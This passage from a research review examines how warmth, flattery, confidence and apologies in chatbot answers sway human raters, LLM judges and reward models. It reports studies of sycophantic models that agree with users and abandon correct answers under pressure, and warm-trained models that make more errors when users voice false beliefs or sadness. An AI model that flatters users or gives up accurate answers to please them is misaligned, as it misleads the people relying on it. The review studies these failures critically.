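Neither outcome is suited to testing warmth bias, because people may choose a chatbot's answer when they have no better idea, and the flood experiment had no correct answer by design. A more direct study would show each rater one version of an answer, right or wrong, and ask only how accurate it is. Warren and colleagues did nearly the same thing for displayed confidence, with more than 5,000 people, and their design would be easy to copy for warmth.

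### What happens on a public leaderboard

In 2025, Arena examined whether tone affected its users' votes. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (such as very enthusiastic or cheerful). The prompt told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and judge the chatbot's style, not how happy the subject was. Arena also counted emojis.

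It then added these measures to the regression it already used to adjust rankings for length and formatting. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = r_A - r_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(z_{k,A} - z_{k,B})$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each $z_k$ is a feature of a response, such as its number of emojis or whether its tone is very positive, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature adds to a response's chances of winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the $r$ values, so a model no longer gets credit for these features.

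Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. When Arena left out the formatting measures, a positive tone still had a strong positive coefficient, and neutral and negative tones counted against a response.

Arena also published simple win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time and negative ones 65 percent of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer responses that do it.

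That explanation shows why the win rates can't be read as effects of tone. A savage reply to "Roast me" wins because it does what the user asked, and a very positive response may win because it is better in some other way. Suppose voters ignore tone, always choose a response that solves the problem over one that doesn't, and otherwise choose at random. Very positive responses would still beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time if they solved the problem in 78 percent of cases and neutral ones did so in 50 percent. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still account for much of the result.

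The regression deals with part of this problem by giving each model its own score, $r$, which accounts for the strength of a strong model that is always cheerful. But one model's responses also vary in quality, and their tone may vary with it. A chatbot that refuses a request will usually sound flatter than one that has written a working program. A bad answer can also affect the tone of later responses. Arena classified whole conversations, and a chatbot will probably sound less cheerful for the rest of a conversation after its user points out a mistake.

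Arena notes that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated, and calls the analysis observational. Adjusting for tone can also overcorrect, because a user who wants comfort or a joke has good reason to vote on tone. A model that falls in the adjusted ranking therefore didn't necessarily win its votes unfairly.

Matched pairs avoid most of these difficulties and give a much less striking result. In the double-rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made, people chose the more flattering response only about half the time.

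### Do people like the manner or the agreement?

A warm chatbot often agrees with its user, and people may like it for the agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studied four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. An "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while staying respectful. A "soft-sycophantic" version had to be supportive and look for what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising concerns. A "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

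The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept pressing the model to abandon its answer to a factual question. In another, GPT-4o judged whether replies affirmed the user, avoided direct disagreement or accepted the user's assumptions.

Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the assistant. They then rated it on five-point scales. The last column shows how much each version's respect ratings differed from the objective version's, after statistical adjustment.

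| Version | Affirmed the user | Avoided direct disagreement | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct under pressure | Respect rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 54% | 20% | 82% | – |
| Baseline | 78% | 81% | 50% | 60% | +0.78 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 91% | 59% | 45% | +0.71 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 90% | 72% | 9% | +0.81 |

People rated the objective version well below the others on respect and satisfaction, with satisfaction gaps of 0.47 to 0.64 points. They trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap because the version that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers was the least popular.

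Comparing the objective version with the baseline can't isolate the effect of tone, because the objective version disagreed both more often and more bluntly. Naveed and Fain say that their instructions didn't vary agreement and conversational style separately.

Comparing the two sycophantic versions is more useful. They affirmed users and avoided direct disagreement at almost identical rates, so their manner was probably similar. But the hard version abandoned far more correct answers, at least in the tests. Their ratings still differed by only about 0.1 points for respect and 0.05 for satisfaction, which could mean that people respond more to a reply's manner than to whether it abandons a correct answer.

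But the questions in the policy discussions had no correct answers, so the hard version had few chances to abandon one. Participants may not have seen the difference. For the same reason, the study can't show that anyone preferred an inaccurate response to an accurate one. Extra validation also didn't help the sycophantic versions, which scored no better than the baseline. The baseline was already quite agreeable, and its average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement.

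In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those who used the baseline. The blunter feedback therefore led to somewhat more revision, but the final emails were not detectably better or worse, so there was no measurable gain to offset the lower approval found in the discussions.

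*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied manner and substance separately. In an experiment with 224 people, a chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting raised trust in the neutral chatbot but lowered trust in the complimentary one, which also seemed less authentic. Compliments apparently made people suspicious when the chatbot also moved toward their view. This suggests that the effect of warmth on raters depends on the content it accompanies, so a test that used only one kind of content could get the direction of the effect wrong.

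*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, changed the substance of a chatbot's responses while keeping the tone kind. Its three experiments included 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to regard the user as in the wrong but to keep a "polite, respectful, and empathic tone". People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that giving the sycophantic responses a neutral, machine-like tone did not change these effects.

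People's intentions, then, changed mainly because they were told they were right. This doesn't settle what drives ratings, since a person might enjoy a warm reply more without acting on it any differently. But it suggests that results about sycophancy are poor evidence about warmth.

### Apologies after a mistake

Research on apologies mostly compares one apology with another. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 162 people read chats where a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot gives the wrong time for a booking in one chat and invents a citation in another. In the third, it suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem-solving and teamwork, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy.

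Participants then chose between two replies. Every reply began with an apology and ended with the same successful correction, but what came between them differed. These are the versions for the booking:

| Apology | Wording before the correct time |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanatory | "I'm sorry", and an admission that the chatbot "didn't account for the time zone difference" |
| Empathic | "I'm so sorry", and a remark that the mix-up "might have caused some confusion and inconvenience" |

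Each participant compared all three pairs of apologies for each of the three mistakes. Across all the choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones, but the order depended on the mistake:

| Mistake | Significant preferences |
|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory over empathic, and both over rote |
| Invented citation | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic over explanatory and over rote |

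The authors corrected for making several comparisons. Without that correction, the preference for explanatory over rote apologies after the invented citation would also have been statistically significant (p = 0.04).

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61 percent liked its brevity. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, 12 percent thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This may be why explanatory apologies did badly in the chat about gender bias, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data. A few people who rejected an empathic apology found it grovelling or patronising.

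The explanatory apology adds information as well as changing the tone. The remark about time zones tells Alice why the first time she was given was wrong, which gives her a reason to believe the second. A rater who prefers that reply is rewarding useful content. The comparison between empathic and rote apologies is closer to a test of tone, though the empathic version is also longer and says what harm the mistake may have done. Raters preferred the empathic version in two of the three chats, which is moderate evidence that people like some warmth in an apology. However, they were choosing the reply they preferred, and warmth is a good reason to prefer one.

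Since every reply contained the word "sorry", the experiment can't show whether people like apologies at all. Testing that would require a fourth version that gave only the right time. Participants also knew that the correction was right, because Alice accepted it, but an annotator who can't check a correction might take an apology as a sign that the chatbot is honest or that it is unreliable. The experiment used only one chat for each kind of mistake, so the results may reflect those particular stories. People might respond differently to a chatbot that got a drug dose wrong instead of a booking time.

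*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research published from 2020 to 2023, divides an apology into twelve components. They include the word "sorry" (which the review calls the cue), an explanation, an acknowledgement of the harm and an offer of repair. In these terms, Ashktorab and colleagues kept the cue and the repair in every version and varied what they added to them. A tone perturbation test for apology would instead add or remove the cue and keep any explanation the same.

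Harland and colleagues also describe earlier work in which an apology restored how much people liked a robot, but did less to restore how intelligent they thought it was. This matters for ratings of AI responses because a single overall score would combine the two. The review found that results were hard to compare across studies because they used different systems, offences and kinds of apology. Many of the studies involved robots, and a robot apologising in person is quite different from a line of text at the top of an answer.

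Raters may find it harder to judge an apology when there was no mistake, as in the boiling-point example. "I'm sorry, I should have answered this sooner" adds no information about the temperature of the water. If it lowers an accuracy score, the rater has probably mistaken politeness for an admission of error. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### Is warmth a useful cue to accuracy?

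The available evidence suggests that warm answers are either about as accurate as other answers or slightly less accurate. Raters who can't check an answer therefore seem to have no good reason to treat its warmth as a sign that it is right.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training five models to be warm increased their errors by an average of 7.4 percentage points, but the increase varied with what users said. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when users expressed sadness, warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, compared with 6.8 points more for the same questions without any personal remarks. When users stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points, and when they also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points. Warmth was therefore a worse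 sign of accuracy in the conversations where people would most welcome it.

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth was the cause. They argue that training a model on any casual conversations can make it worse at factual tests, because the conversations look so different from the tests. They trained three small models, including the DeepSeek model described earlier, on nearly 16,000 conversations with either warm or original replies. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on three tests that both papers used. Shi and colleagues' figures are averages over their three models.

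| Test | Warm training, Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm training, Shi and colleagues | Original wording, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The two papers ran the tests differently, so the last two columns are the useful ones to compare. The models lost about the same amount of accuracy whether or not the replies were warm.

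However, as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. If the conversations themselves had caused the increase in errors, the cold models should have got worse too.

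The results from both controls may be right. A cold rewrite removes the original replies' chattiness, so they look more like short answers to factual questions. Warm training could then be worse than cold training but no worse than training on ordinary chatbot replies. Ibrahim and colleagues also used about a tenth as many conversations as Shi and colleagues, and most of their models were larger. Their warm models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and school maths, whereas one of Shi and colleagues' models lost more than 20 points in maths. So Shi and colleagues have shown that the training material can cause losses of this size, but not that it caused the losses in the earlier paper.

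Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, avoids the dispute over training material. Both papers found that performance still fell somewhat. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses from instructions than from training. In the newer paper, the friendly prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 percent, but the model scored highest with a prompt that asked for warmth only when the user was emotional. This suggests that the harm comes from applying warmth indiscriminately.

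Another result from Shi and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained the three models on material that resembled the tests, which largely prevented the losses in accuracy. But when all of the training replies were warm, the models' scores still fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. When the tone suited the subject, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. The study didn't include a version with only plain replies, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to warmth rather than other features of the training.

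A rater needs to know only whether warmth and errors occur together, while a developer also needs to know whether warmth causes the errors. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of questions wrong and its warm copy gets 27.4 percent wrong, matching the average increase of 7.4 percentage points that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A rater who sees equal numbers of answers from each should expect 23.7 percent of them to be wrong. If an answer is warm, the rater should raise that estimate to 27.4 percent, which is hardly a reason to change a score. For the models that Shi and colleagues trained on ordinary conversations, warmth would not help a rater predict errors on the three tests in the table. Neither set of results gives a rater a reason to score an answer higher for accuracy because it is warm.

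## Do language models used as judges respond to tone in the same way?

Like people, LLM judges tend to score confident answers above hedged ones. They also seem to favour flattery more than people do, based on the one experiment here that showed both groups the same pairs. But judges differ so much that no single figure describes them. In one benchmark, when responses were rewritten so that tone favoured the worse one, the least affected judge lost 6 percent of its correct choices and the most affected lost 68 percent.

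All the judges in these experiments came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced most of them, so each result describes a particular model. The experiments mostly concern flattery, emotion and confidence, which overlap with warmth but aren't the same as it, and none of them tested an apology.

### The same flattering answers, shown to people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions in which a user expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They made each pair of responses by double rewriting, so GPT-4o wrote both the flattering version and the plain one. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose the better version or marked a tie. Three people also rated each pair, and their majority vote determined the human verdict.

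The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The human figure comes from only 85 pairs, after ties and split votes were removed, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 39 to 61 percent. The judges' rates are well above that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

People who weren't paying attention could also produce a figure of 50 percent. The votes on individual pairs look rather random. Agreement averaged 74 percent on a scale that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and three people tossing coins would average 75 percent. But under the same voting procedure, people showed clear preferences on other features, choosing the version with more jargon only 21 percent of the time and the longer version 34 percent. It seems more likely that flattery mattered little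 to them, or that they disagreed about it, than that they voted carelessly.

The judges may have been rewarding agreement with the user more than tone. The rewriting prompt instructed GPT-4o to make each response "more agreeable with the user", for instance by "validating their perspective". A response to the question about modern art could do that by praising the user for raising it or by conceding that modern art is lazy. People and models read the same pairs, so this mixture of tone and agreement can't by itself explain why they chose differently. The judges were also instructed only to choose the better response, so choosing the flattering one wasn't necessarily a mistake about accuracy.

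Unlike the LLM judges, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or less often. All four were trained on a collection of preference data called Skywork. So not all models that rate responses favour flattery. A developer could train a model with one of these reward models, use an LLM judge to compare the finished versions, and find that the judge favoured flattery that the training had not encouraged.

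The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on about 41 percent of the flattery pairs. This may not be a serious fault, because if the majority's choices were close to random, any rater would disagree with about half of them.

### Can tone make a judge choose the worse answer?

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure how often irrelevant features make a judge switch from a correct choice to a wrong one. It covers twelve biases, two of which, assertiveness and sentiment, concern tone.

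The assertiveness and sentiment tests each used 500 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had marked the better response, and excluded pairs in which the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both responses in each pair. In the assertiveness test, it made the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive. In the sentiment test, it removed emotional language from the better response and added some to the worse one.

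For the boiling-point question, the assertiveness test might start with the plain answers "about 93 °C" and "about 97 °C". The judge would then compare rewritten versions, "It's probably about 93 °C" and "It is undoubtedly about 97 °C". Unlike a matched pair, these responses differ in quality as well as tone. The rewrite makes the better one more hesitant and the worse one more assertive, to test whether tone can outweigh the difference in quality.

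The benchmark's main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{choices that were right before the rewrite but wrong after it}}{\text{choices that were right before the rewrite}}$$

A judge that was right about 300 original pairs and wrong about 30 of those after the rewrite would have a rate of 10 percent. Pairs it got wrong before the rewrite don't count.

Zhou and colleagues tested eighteen judges. The table shows nine of them, with their accuracy on the original assertiveness pairs and their rates for the two kinds of tone.

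| Judge | Kind | Right before the rewrite | Rate for assertiveness | Rate for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose LLM | 87.2% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | General-purpose LLM | 85.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose LLM | 88.6% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose LLM | 88.3% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose LLM | 67.5% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
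| Selene 1 Mini 8B | LLM trained to judge | 80.1% | 43.8% | 20.6% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | LLM trained to judge | 64.1% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 86.0% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 80.1% | 28.1% | 12.4% |

All eighteen judges had a higher rate for assertiveness than for sentiment, possibly because confidence is more closely related to truth than emotion is, which makes it a more useful cue when a judge can't determine the facts. The assertiveness rewrites may also have been stronger. The sentiment test is closer to warmth than the assertiveness test is, but not very close. Zhou and colleagues' example of a delighted answer about 0.11 and 0.9 expresses pleasure at a number but no particular goodwill towards the reader.

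Training a model specifically to write verdicts did not protect it from this bias. The four judges trained this way had assertiveness rates between 26 and 68 percent. Two similarly small general-purpose models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, did better, at 23 and 18 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on judgements can teach a model to rely on superficial cues.

They also credit the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to those models' ability to reason before they answer. That may be part of the explanation, but Kimi K2 had rates just as low without extended reasoning.

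A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it resists tone. Selene and GRM were equally accurate on the original assertiveness pairs, yet Selene's rate was 16 points higher. Another reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was right about 84 percent of those pairs, two points below Skywork-Reward-V2, but its rate was more than three times as high (20.7 percent against 6.3).

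Small differences at the top of the table could be due to chance. Claude's 5.9 percent comes from about 18 changed choices out of 306, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 9 percent, so the test can't show whether Claude or Skywork-Reward-V2 is less affected by an assertive tone.

### How much of the rate is bias?

The Bias Sensitivity Rate counts the choices that a rewrite changes from right to wrong, but not the reverse. Zhou and colleagues report both numbers for all the biases combined, covering twelve biases for LLM judges and nine for reward models.

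| Judge | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Rate | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,504 | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,504 | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 4,504 | 1,251 | 352 | 42.4% | 20.0 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3,004 | 288 | 243 | 11.4% | 1.5 points |

Claude's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 83.9 to 81.8 percent, despite its rate of 10.2 percent, because it also corrected 291 of its 727 original mistakes. Many of the choices it changed were probably close calls that almost any rewording could have reversed. If it had changed 291 choices in each direction, its accuracy would have stayed the same, but its rate would still have been 7.7 percent.

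Ranking judges by the rate can also put them in the wrong order for lost accuracy. Prometheus had a higher rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but lost slightly less accuracy, because it corrected far more mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether changes in the two directions were equally common. For Claude they clearly were not, so the altered features did make it more likely to choose the worse response, though not by much. For the Skywork model, the difference between 288 changes in one direction and 243 in the other could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

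The results for assertiveness and sentiment aren't split by direction, so we can't tell how much of Claude's 5.9 percent for assertiveness is bias and how much is random inconsistency. The same doubt applies to some of the high rates. A judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50 percent, so Prometheus's 51.4 percent for sentiment could come from either instability or bias. Its 68.4 percent for assertiveness is too high to be explained by instability alone, and almost certainly includes a real preference for confident wording.

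The benchmark also has no control rewrite to show how many choices would have changed anyway, so the rate includes the effects of any changes that Gemini 2.0 Flash makes to every text it rewrites.

For reward models, the average score lead of the better response over the worse one is a more sensitive measure, because it includes changes in pairs where the winner stays the same. This lead shrank for all seven reward models after the rewrites, but by very different amounts. It fell 7 percent for the Skywork model in the table, from 9.15 to 8.54, and 45 percent for GRM, from 3.77 to 2.06. These figures also combine nine biases, so they are only indirect evidence about tone.

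### The pairs that the filter removed

A rewrite can accidentally make the worse response better. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who wrote "I want to argue with you". The better response cheerfully offered a civil debate. A model reformatted the worse response to look more attractive, but the result was a useful guide to arguing well and was no longer the worse of the two.

To remove such cases from the benchmark, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between the rewritten responses, and kept a pair only if Gemini's choice matched the original human preference. This left 351 of 500 pairs for assertiveness and 397 of 500 for sentiment.

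However, Gemini is also an LLM judge. It may have rejected a pair because the rewrite changed which response was better, or because it disagreed with the annotators even before the rewrite. But it may also have rejected a pair because the assertive tone changed its verdict. The filter discards pairs of this last kind, in which tone matters most.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a judge is right about 400 original pairs, and the change of tone misleads it on 60 of them, so its true error rate is 15 percent. If the tone also misleads Gemini on 40 of those 60, the filter removes those 40. The judge is then wrong on 20 of the remaining 360, and its measured error rate is 5.6 percent. A judge will look better the more its weaknesses resemble Gemini's.

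The filter may also explain some of the mistakes that Claude corrected. A pair could enter the benchmark only if a strong model judged its rewritten version correctly, but there was no such requirement for the original version. The rewritten pairs could therefore be easier on average, which would hide some of the harm from the change in tone.

Two doctoral students checked a sample of the pairs kept in the benchmark and found that the original order of quality still held in 15 of 16 assertiveness pairs and all 12 sentiment pairs. That is reassuring about the kept pairs, but the students didn't check the discarded ones. People could read a sample of those and count how many Gemini had rejected only because of tone.

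Another difficulty is that annotators may have preferred a response partly because it was clear and direct. If the rewrite makes that response hesitant, a judge that switches its choice is responding to the loss of something the annotators valued. The two students were told to ignore tone and consider only the substance, but the judges were choosing the better response overall. Using questions with right or wrong answers would avoid this problem.

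### Hedged answers in a job interview

JudgeBiasBench changes both responses at once, so it can't show whether judges reward assertiveness or penalise hesitation. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) looked at hedging more directly, in a study of automated hiring. The researchers collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and prepared a confident answer and a hedged answer to each. The hedged answers used phrases such as "I think", "sort of" and "it seems like". GPT-4o helped write the variations, and the researchers checked by hand that the content stayed the same.

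Each simulated interview used ten randomly chosen questions. An LLM scored every answer on a five-point scale, gave its reasons, and recommended whether to advance the candidate. The researchers ran 20 interviews in each style with each of seven models, most of them small. The models included Llama versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Phi-4, Command R+ and OLMoE.

Every model scored confident answers higher than hedged ones. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, which is about 20 percent lower. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6 percent, which fits these averages only if the difference is calculated as a percentage of the hedged score.) The difference could easily affect whether a candidate advances, because the researchers' software used a threshold of 3.0, which falls between the two averages.

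The judges' written reasons suggest that hedging affected more than their opinion of the candidate's manner. For each model, Kharchenko and colleagues read the reasons given for eleven interviews of each kind. The table shows how often the larger Llama model, the least even-handed of those they analysed, made certain comments.

| Comment by Llama 70B | Confident interviews (of 11) | Hedged interviews (of 11) |
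|---|---|---|
| Praised the clarity of the answers | 8 | 0 |
| Praised soft skills such as empathy or initiative | 8 | 4 |
| Found at least a basic technical understanding | 7 | 2 |
| Found a clear technical understanding | 5 | 0 |

Calling a heavily hedged answer less clear is reasonable. The technical comments are more troubling because the technical content was meant to be the same. They resemble the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected in people.

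Command R+, the model that treated confident and hedged interviews most equally, showed a milder version of the pattern. It praised clarity in all eleven confident interviews and eight of the hedged ones, and soft skills in nine confident interviews and four hedged ones.

Judges complained about a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take these similar figures as a sign that the two sets of answers were equally detailed. But equally detailed answers should have drawn complaints equally often. The gap may be due to chance, but it could also be another effect of hedging.

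Some of the difference in scores may be fair rather than biased, since hedges can weaken what an answer claims and communication is part of the job. The experiment had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models marked down hedged answers more than people would. It also can't show whether a hedge lowered the score of a good answer more than a bad one, because it included no deliberately wrong answers.

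The paper's concern is that models will disadvantage women, who hedge more often than men in job interviews. But in the corpus it cites, the difference is small: women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3. The experiment compared answers full of hedges with answers that had none, so its gap of 0.67 points is probably far larger than the disadvantage caused by the average difference between women and men. Someone of either sex who hedges constantly would be at greater risk of being marked down.

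### Tone compared with other cues

A judge that responds to tone may respond much more strongly to something else. Xu and colleagues had seven LLM judges score 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks, first unaltered and then with seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. They report the separate effect of each cue for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average score of 5.84 on a scale from 1 to 10.

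| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (scholarly or exasperated wording) | +0.17 | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Named source ("GPT-4" or "GPT-2") | +0.01 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Author's identity | −0.19 | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 | 0.76 |
| Citations, or notes that they are missing | +0.02 | −0.79 | 0.81 |
| Reviewers' opinion (the "bandwagon" cue) | −0.46 | −1.56 | 1.10 |
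| Claim that someone revised the answer, or that nobody did | +0.77 | −0.57 | 1.34 |

Tone had the smallest gap of the seven. An exasperated tone lowered an answer's score by 0.07 points, while a note saying that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered it by 1.56. Part of that 1.56 may come from the presence of a note, since a note saying that reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the score. The gap of 1.10 between the two notes is therefore a better measure of how much the reviewers' supposed opinion mattered, and it is more than four times the gap for tone.

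Neither of the two tones was warm, however. One question asks where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at the trees. The exasperated answer begins "How could this be any clearer?" and calls the moss "wretched" and "damp" before concluding that he is in a forest. It sounds hostile but also very confident. If the judge penalized the hostility and rewarded the confidence, the two effects could have largely cancelled out, leaving the 0.07.

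In the scholarly answer, moss and trees are "taxonomically associated" with a forest biome. This misuses the word, since taxonomy classifies living things, not the places where they grow. Scholarly wording still raised scores by about 0.3 points on two sets of difficult knowledge questions and one set about common misconceptions, but it made almost no difference on school maths.

People's quality ratings of the altered answers passed equivalence tests for every cue except the named source, which was not tested. This suggests that the tone rewrites did little damage to the content, so Llama's small response to them was probably not caused by lost information.

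Xu and colleagues also argue that the judge overreacted to cues such as the reviewers' opinion, because people gave the answers almost identical ratings with and without the note. But the people saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer itself had not changed, while the judge scored each version separately. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people are less susceptible than the model, since someone who saw only the version with the bad reviews, and couldn't check the answer, might well have marked it down too.

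The results for tone may not carry over to the other six judges, for which Xu and colleagues report only averages. On average, all the judges lowered their scores for unfavourable cues, but by different amounts. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.36 points, Llama 3.1 8B by 0.85 and Qwen3 14B by 0.94.

Xu and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text and passes to the next. At a late layer, the activations for unaltered answers formed a tight cluster. Most of those for altered answers were far from it, including those for answers with scholarly wording, even though that wording hardly changed the score.

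A program that read the judge's activations could tell unaltered answers from unfavourably altered ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting which answers would lose a point or more was harder, and the best program scored 0.82 on benchmarks it had not seen in training. A judge's activations can therefore carry clear information about a cue that has little influence on its verdict, so a test that measured only traces of tone inside the model would exaggerate the bias.

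To find out whether such activations affect scores, the researchers worked out the typical direction in which a cue moved them. They then pushed the activations for an unaltered answer the same way:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Pushing in the direction of bad reviews moved the scores by 3.4 points, although the text contained no reviews. An equally strong push in a random direction moved them by 0.3. The researchers report this test for five of the seven cues, but not for tone, so it is unclear whether the traces that tone leaves inside the model affect its scores.

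## How much tone bias remains after responses or scores have been neutralized?

In several experiments, retraining a judge or warning it about a bias roughly halved its measured response to irrelevant cues. But none of these experiments tested warmth, and some of the retrained judges may now penalise features they used to reward. An experimenter has to put matched pairs through a procedure and compare their scores to find out how much tone bias it leaves.

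### Where neutralization acts

Neutralization is any step meant to stop tone from affecting an evaluation. Such a step can change the text, the rater, the question or the scores.

| Step | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting responses in a plain style | The text | The rewrite leaves traces of tone or alters the content |
| Instructing or training raters | The rater | Raters forget the instruction or overdo it |
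| Asking for accuracy separately | The question | A good impression still colours the answer |
| Adjusting scores by regression | The scores | Every warm answer gets the same correction, though warmth helped some more than others |
| Calibrating a judge | The scores | The judge inherits the biases in the human ratings it learns from |
| Retraining a model on matched pairs | The rater | The model learns to dislike the tone |

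A plain-style rewrite would turn "What a lovely thing to wonder about! At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 97 °C. Take care up there!" into "At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 97 °C." Raters would then see the wrong temperature without the friendliness. A search found no experiment that compared people's ratings before and after such a rewrite.

The nearest match is *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019), a paper on programs that rewrite text in another style. It had people compare the content of two texts after masking the words on a list of stylistic terms, so that raters didn't each have to decide which words to ignore. Masking "lovely" in the boiling-point answer would still leave "What a … thing to wonder about!", and most raters could guess the missing word.

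To instruct raters, researchers might have annotators practise on pairs with known answers, or add a warning to an LLM judge's prompt. Asking about accuracy separately gives raters another place to record that they liked an answer. This doesn't remove the bias completely, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked factual errors separately and still reported the fewest in assertive responses.

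Regression estimates how many points a tone adds across many ratings and subtracts them. Arena adjusts its leaderboard with this method, which *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, first applied there to length and formatting.

Calibration compares a judge's stated confidence with what people actually chose. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), the judge gives the probability that a person would prefer the first of two responses. A second program then learns corrections for groups of comparisons in which the judge tends to be wrong. The paper defines bias in a group as

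$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\bar{y}_{g,I} - \bar{p}_{g,I}\,\right|$$

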